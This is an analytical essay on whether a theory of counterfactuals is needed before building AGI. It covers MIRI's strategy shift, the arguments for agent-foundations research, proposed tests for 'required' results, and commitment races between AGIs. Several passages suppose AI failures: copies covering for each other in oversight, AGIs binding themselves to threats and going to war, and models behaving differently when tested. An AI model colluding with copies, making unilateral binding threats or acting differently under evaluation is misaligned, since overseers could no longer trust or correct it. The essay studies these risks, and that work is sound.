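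Decision theory may still be easier to check than most philosophy. Wei Dai finds it relatively tractable because a theory has to solve so many problems at once, which makes real progress easier to recognize, though he admits that the lack of clear progress in recent years counts against this. An AI system that proposed a theory of counterfactuals would have to say what it implies for the two bills, the smoking lesion, the security guard and the two players who cooperate 1 per cent of the time. Other systems could search for new cases where the theory fails, and people could check many of those cases themselves. Success with checkable answers carries over to this work, but not to deciding which failures are acceptable when every theory has some. For that, an automated researcher would need guidance from people or a philosophy it had learned from them.

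### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI no longer expects to provide the understanding it argued must come first. In January 2024, it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had become more pessimistic about technical alignment work succeeding unless governments gave the field more time. In a poll of most of its researchers a few months earlier, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to continue its work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such research would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

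Shah had said that researchers might not solve agent foundations before powerful AI arrived, and the people who had sponsored the work for years now expected the same, but they had not conceded that the theory was unnecessary. Someone who thinks that AI builders need a theory first and won't have it in time should conclude that the builders ought not to go ahead, and MIRI now asks governments for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Its leaders also did not single out counterfactuals as a mistake, since they are pessimistic about technical alignment research in general, including their own later engineering projects.

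Soares and Yudkowsky didn't adopt Shah's plan either. They think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability. They would rather find ways to make people much more intelligent, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those people. Such researchers would start with human values, which is an advantage over a machine. Carlsmith also supports careful work on increasing human intelligence, but he worries that it would take longer than developers are likely to wait.

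Opinions within MIRI differed. A footnote to the 2024 strategy recorded a dissenting view that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research and use its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" for the research it had produced.

Someone outside the organization had drafted an open letter against dropping the team, because they wanted its research to be ready in case AI systems could later help with it. After talking with the team, they decided not to publish the letter, concluding that the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in their work. Preparing research for AI systems to continue gives agent foundations a purpose even under Shah's plan, and partly answers Soares and Fallenstein's worry about delegation.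 A request to "find out what counterfactuals are" is about as vague as a request for good ways to revise one's confidence. The work is much easier to supervise if the request is for a rule that meets a stated list of conditions and comes with a record of which repairs failed and why. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested understood their questions well enough but couldn't tell when they had answered them. People who had already worked on the problem could give such agents at least part of the standard for judging an answer.

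## How to tell a required result from a useful one

An AI system working on counterfactuals would need a standard for judging when it had finished. People who argue about whether this work is necessary also need one, but they seldom state what would show whether developers can align an AGI without a theory of counterfactuals.

### How MIRI chose its problems

Soares and Fallenstein gave four criteria for putting a problem on their 2014 agenda. It had to be tractable, so that researchers could make progress before anyone had a working design for a system smarter than people. It had to be uncrowded, with few people working on it and a chance that ordinary AI research might never solve it. It had to be focused, so that a solution would help people build aligned systems, not just intelligent ones. And it had to be something people couldn't safely hand over to machines.

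The first two grounds help a small research group decide where its work will add most, but they have little to do with whether anyone needs the result. For instance, Soares and Fallenstein consider program verification (using mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification) "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but they left it off the agenda because plenty of people were already studying it. So meeting their criteria is neither necessary nor sufficient for a problem to matter.

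Focus is more relevant to whether a theory is required. If a theory helps only with alignment, companies that want capable systems have little reason to develop it and may build those systems without it. The theory is therefore likely to be missing, but someone still has to show that its absence would do harm.

Only the fourth ground bears on whether the theory of counterfactuals is required before AGI. If developers need the theory and can't trust a machine to find it, people have to find it before they build the machine. The danger of delegating the search matters only if developers need the theory at all.

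### Four arguments for the same research

Issa Rice noticed that people who defended highly reliable agent design (HRAD) were often making different claims. He sorted these claims in a forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), which he later turned into a paper with David Manheim. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022) distinguishes four arguments.

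The most modest argument, incidental utility, is that the research teaches people something useful about AI safety. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory helps people understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures could fail. A second argument, deconfusion, is that people have no hope of aligning advanced AI while they are this confused about things like counterfactuals and agency. This argument requires people to become much less confused, but not to find an exact theory.

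The other two do require an exact theory. For precise specification, the theory has to let people build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. For prediction, it has to let them take any agent, including a neural network that nobody understands, and forecast roughly what it will do. Rice and Manheim express the difference with quantifiers. If P(x) means that people can understand and predict how the AI system x will act, the two arguments need theories that achieve, respectively,

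$$\exists x\, P(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall x\, P(x)$$

Of the four, only incidental utility is consistent with alignment being possible without the research. It is also the easiest to defend, so readers can mistake a good defense of it for a defense of one of the others. Rice and Manheim found MIRI researchers who had argued for deconfusion, and one who expected people to eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. They found none who had argued from prediction, although some critics seemed to think this was MIRI's argument.

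They also summarize the case for the research in a logical formula:

$$M \land F \land \big(A \lor (B \land C) \lor D\big)$$

M is the claim that AI safety matters, and F is the claim that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. A is the claim that even an imprecise theory of rationality can help align AGI. B is that people can find a precise theory, C is that such a theory would help, and D is that they can find one that predicts arbitrary agents. Shah rejects A. He thinks an imprecise theory can support conclusions only about things close to its subject, and that a theory of ideal reasoners is at least two steps from AGI, with machine learning in between. Dewey seems to reject C, the claim that a precise theory would help.

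But the whole formula could be true even if the theory isn't required. A and C are only about whether a theory would help, and F is only about whether the main alternative will probably fail. Someone who gives that alternative a 20 per cent chance of success can accept F and still think developers might align an AGI without the theory.

A commenter under Rice's post came closer to defining what is required. The commenter considered all the research that mainstream AI developers will have done by the time they can build AGI, and asked for the smallest addition that would let them build an aligned one. Alignment researchers, the commenter thought, should work on whatever is most likely to be part of that addition. This is a sensible way to choose a project, but the smallest addition may not be the only one that works. Suppose developers could succeed by adding either a theory of counterfactuals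 and a way to read neural networks, or a way to read networks, better supervision and a reliable stop button. The theory is in the smaller addition, but developers could do without it. If these were the only two additions that worked, the required result would be a way to read networks, because it is in both.

The standard for success also depends on how strong a case for safety people demand. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, described three standards in the same discussion. The strictest requires a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof or solid evidence that the algorithm is aligned. The second requires a proof only for an impractical algorithm, plus an informal argument that the practical one resembles it closely enough. The third requires rigorous models of every way the system could fail, and informal reasons to think it avoids them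 all. A proof about a system that reasons about its own code would probably need a theory of counterfactuals. The third standard might need only an exact description of how such reasoning goes wrong, and researchers already have part of that. Kosoy thought that a sane civilization would wait until it could meet the strictest standard, but that people should use the best plan available by the time competing projects become too dangerous to ignore.

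### When waiting is dangerous

Shah pointed out that neglecting agent foundations does little harm if nobody can build powerful AI without it, since AGI would then be delayed too. The worrying case is that developers can build powerful AI without the theory, but doing so leads to catastrophe. A third possibility is that they can build it without the theory and nothing goes badly wrong.

Doing the research early could be harmful in Shah's first case. If developers need the theory to build AGI, publishing it brings AGI closer and leaves less time for other work on alignment. Rice and Manheim report that Wei Dai gave a similar worry as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

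Deep learning has made the first case less likely, but it is much weaker evidence about which of the other two holds. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that developers can build powerful AI without the theory, and thinks that if they do, there is a 5 per cent chance that its absence causes a catastrophe. She puts the overall chance of such a catastrophe at 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent. Raising the first number to 100 per cent would increase this only to 5 per cent, while raising the second to 50 per cent would increase it to 45 per cent. So the argument ought to be mainly about the second number, which depends on what could go wrong and whether anything else would prevent it.

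### Five tests

Anyone who claims that a result is required should be able to name a failure and answer these questions about it:

1. Does some step in the case for the system's safety rely on the missing theory?
2. Would the theory prevent this failure, and would every other available measure fail to?
3. Would the failure show up early, in weaker systems, where people could study it cheaply?
4. Could people, or the system itself, correct it afterwards?
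5. Does it become more likely or more harmful as systems become more capable?

The first two tests are about whether the theory is required. A stop button that works because the world the system plans in doesn't contain the stopping code doesn't rely on any theory of logical counterfactuals. But an argument that two copies of a system won't cover for each other relies on some account of how each copy reasons about the other, though perhaps only a rough one. In the second test, "other measures" include leaving out the dangerous feature. For example, if developers can stop a system from making binding promises, they don't need a theory of when it should make them.

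The third and fourth tests are about timing. The theory has to come before AGI only if the failure would stay hidden until it was too late to correct. If people can see the failure in weak systems, they can work on the theory then, provided they are willing to stop building stronger systems while they do. If they can repair it in a strong system, they can wait even longer. The fifth test affects how reassuring the third is, because a failure that grows with capability may look harmless in every system that people have tested. One mathematician who works on AI safety expects alignment problems to come in waves, and expects today's intuitions to be of little use after the first few. He hopes agent foundations will help with the later waves, as quantum mechanics helped physicists at scales where their intuitions had failed.

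Soares might object that the second test is unfair to basic research, which he expects to help with many failures at once. Calculus would also do badly if judged by the specific accidents it had prevented. But this objection only supports the claim that the research is useful. Anyone who claims it is required has to explain why no other source of understanding would be enough.

### Whether Newcomb's problem is a fair test

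The failures people name depend on which problems they accept as tests. Holtman told Leong that he rejected Newcomb's problem, and that this probably made it impossible for him to write anything that would meet the prize criterion. Leong didn't see why, but Holtman had a point. A design with a working stop button can fail on Newcomb's problem for reasons that have nothing to do with the button.

Defenders of the problem answer that software really does face copies, predictors and threats. They also don't need a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose she is right with probability q, and the agent treats her prediction as depending on its choice. Taking one box is better when

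$$1{,}000{,}000\,q > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q) + 1{,}000$$

which holds whenever q is above 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough, because box B can hold a thousand times as much as box A. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the other player has to match the agent more than 75 per cent of the time. So how good a predictor must be depends on what is at stake, and a fairly poor one may be enough to matter.

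But the theory is also least settled for poor predictors. If someone guesses that a system will take one box, and her only reason is that most systems from the same company do, it is unclear whether the system should suppose that a different choice would have changed her guess. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty by making the predictor nearly perfect, so it is better evidence that such situations matter than that any particular theory handles the realistic ones.

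Holtman also has a good reply, which is that developers decide where a system works, who can read its code and how many copies run. The system's answer to Newcomb's problem matters a great deal if they plan to run thousands of copies that negotiate with strangers, but not if they can keep it away from copies and predictors. A puzzle is a fair test of a system if developers can't rule out that it will face a similar situation, and if a wrong answer there would do real harm. By that standard, the prisoner's dilemma between copies is a fair test of many systems in use today, but the problem of the troll who blows up bridges is a fair test of very few.

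### Racing to commit

Threats seem the most promising place to look for a failure that developers would have to prevent before building AGI. *The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Alignment Forum, 2019) describes agents that choose only by the consequences they expect. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, fair or not, unless doing so would damage its reputation too much.

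An agent facing others like this does best by committing itself to a choice before they do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve or crash, so he swerves. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

For AI systems, being first depends mainly on what an agent knows when it commits, rather than on clock time. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own will adapt to it. So each agent has a reason to commit before it has learned much about the others, even though it would choose more wisely if it waited. An agent that adopts an updateless policy in effect makes many commitments at once, and it has to decide how long to think first.

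Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each decide early on to punish bullies severely, but with slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have to divide 60 units of energy. Agent A can use all of it, but agent B has no use for more than 30. If A gets a units, the two rules are

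$$\text{Nash: maximize } a \times \min\!\Big(1, \frac{60-a}{30}\Big) \qquad \text{Kalai-Smorodinsky: } \frac{a}{60} = \frac{60-a}{30}$$

The Nash solution gives each agent 30 units, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 40 and B 20. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A insists on 40 and B on 30, but only 60 units are available. Each considers the other a bully, and they go to war over commitments that had seemed fair when they made them many years earlier.

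Kokotajlo argues that an AGI could bind itself by altering its own code, and anyone who could read the code would know that the commitment was real. A person can't bind himself for life just by deciding to, which may be why people seldom ruin themselves this way. Even an intelligent system might not see the disaster coming, because the pressure to commit begins early, when the system may not yet be wise enough. Kokotajlo called his claims "weakly held" and wasn't certain that the problem was a big one.

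Others have found the problem hard to dismiss. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still hoped the proposed solution could stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

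A policy of never giving in can also cost more than paying. The man with the virus would not threaten a system known to refuse, but other people might have committed themselves to carrying out their threats whatever the system does. Suppose ten people would threaten a system that pays. Paying each of them $100 million costs it $1 billion. If it refuses, only those who have committed themselves go ahead, and each costs it $150 million. Refusing is cheaper if there are six or fewer of them, but with seven it costs $1.05 billion.

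These races are partly a problem about counterfactuals, because an agent decides to commit based on what it thinks others would do if it didn't. A better theory might correct that belief. But in a later discussion, Kokotajlo conceded that there may be no simple rule of the same family as CDT, EDT and UDT that does well among many different agents that learn about each other. He thought many ordinary people might do better than any such rule. In that case, developers could have an elegant theory of counterfactuals and still build systems that go to war over 60 units of energy.

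Some protection may also be possible without the theory. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, recommends changes to bargaining strategies that leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose a war would destroy 40 of the 60 units and give each agent an even chance of winning the remaining 20. The agents could agree beforehand to toss a coin for all 60 whenever they would have fought. Both do better on average, and neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness. This assumes that they don't make bigger demands because conflict has become less destructive. But AI systems or the people who run them could rule out such agreements by making incompatible commitments first, so the safeguard would have to be in place early, even if the theory was still unfinished.

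### Three failures compared

The table applies the five tests to the five-and-ten failure, to choices correlated across copies, and to early commitments and threats. Answers that come from a source have its name in brackets, and the rest are inferences.

| Test | Five-and-ten | Correlated copies | Commitments and threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the safety case rely on the theory? | Only if the system reasons about its own decision procedure before acting (inference) | It relies on some account of copies if they check each other's work (inference) | It relies on some account of bargaining if the system can bind itself without asking people (inference) |
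| Would only the theory prevent the failure? | No, designers can treat the action as an input to a prediction (Holtman) | Not shown, since developers can use different models as checkers or train in a convention (inference) | Doubtful, since some safeguards need no agreement about fairness (DiGiovanni) |
| Would it show early? | Yes, in programs of a few lines (Demski and Garrabrant) | Partly, since current models already treat similar players very differently (Kundu and colleagues) | Perhaps not, since the clash may come many years after the commitments (Kokotajlo) |
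| Could anyone correct it later? | Yes, while people can change the design (inference) | Yes, while developers can retrain the copies (inference) | Not if the commitment really binds (inference) |
| Does it grow with capability? | Yes for agents that search for proofs, but not clearly for others (inference) | Yes, if there are more copies and they recognize each other better (inference) | Yes, because software can make more devastating and more credible commitments (Kokotajlo) |
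| Verdict | The theory is useful (inference) | A workable rule is required for some uses, but nobody has shown that a definitive theory is (inference) | Some protection may be required first, but it need not be a theory of counterfactuals (inference) |

A defender of agent foundations could object that the wrong banknote in the first column is only one example of a deeper problem, and that the same ignorance about actions an agent won't take could cause some failure nobody has described yet. No list of known failures can rule that out. But a case for safety can also fail because of ignorance about neural networks, people's values or computer security, so the possibility of an undescribed failure doesn't show that developers need this particular theory.

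The verdict on copies would change if all the other measures failed. The case for a general theory would be much stronger if developers found that differently trained models still covered for each other, that every convention developers trained into the models broke down in new situations, and that the system couldn't be run safely without copies. The verdict on commitments would change if safeguards like DiGiovanni's turned out to work only for agents that already had the right counterfactual beliefs about each other.

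### What experiments can settle

Several answers in the table depend on how real systems behave, but Alex Altair, who compared agent foundations to computer science, finds it hard to see how experiments would bear on his own work. He thinks that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, that building one to study it would be too dangerous, and that existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he is interested in. He also thinks people already have the facts they need, such as the mathematics of computation and the design of learning algorithms, and only need to work out what follows from them. He points out that nuclear physicists got their first reactions and detonations mostly right.

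The nuclear example only partly supports Altair, because those physicists had spent years measuring how atomic nuclei absorb and release neutrons. A commenter disputed his other example, Alan Turing. Altair had suggested that Turing was studying computation in order to build better computers. The commenter recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and that others later found his formalism convenient. Altair replied that he hadn't been very confident about this.

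An anonymous critic argued that people and current AI models can both be studied, and both behave somewhat like agents. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, there is little reason to trust it about the first AGI, which may be just as messy. The critic also thought that only observation could show how far the systems people need to align behave like agents. Complexity theory gives another reason for caution, because a theorem can classify an algorithm as fast while ignoring constant factors large enough to make it useless.

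Altair replied that he hadn't used "experiments" to mean all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he intends to apply his theory once he has one. After a little over three years he had nothing ready to check, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. This is a fair defense of how he spends his time, because researchers often need to work out what a question means before they can test an answer, and an experiment on a confused question may teach them nothing.

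A theorem about ideal agents is weak support for the claim that developers must wait for a theory of counterfactuals. That claim is partly about what happens if they don't wait, and the theorem can't establish how often trained systems reason about their own code or whether retraining removes an unwanted behavior. People who claim that developers can manage without the theory need evidence on these questions just as much.

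Agent foundations can produce testable predictions. Another commenter, Nate Showell, had compared the field to string theory, which is very hard to test, and asked for a prediction about current or near-future systems. Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on embedded versions of AIXI, replied that he had already predicted language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at forecasting data drawn from the distribution AIXI starts from, which favors short programs. He reported that they apparently were, but called the evidence very loose. It also concerns prediction rather than counterfactuals.

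Researchers could test counterfactuals similarly. For example, they could let a series of increasingly capable models make binding commitments in a bargaining game, and see whether the stronger models commit earlier and clash more often. If they did, the last column of the table would be supported by experimental evidence as well as argument. If they learned about each other before committing, the case for urgency would be weaker, though a model that knew it was being tested might behave differently elsewhere. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside researchers at its February workshop on safeguards like DiGiovanni's stressed the need both to clarify the concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behavior.
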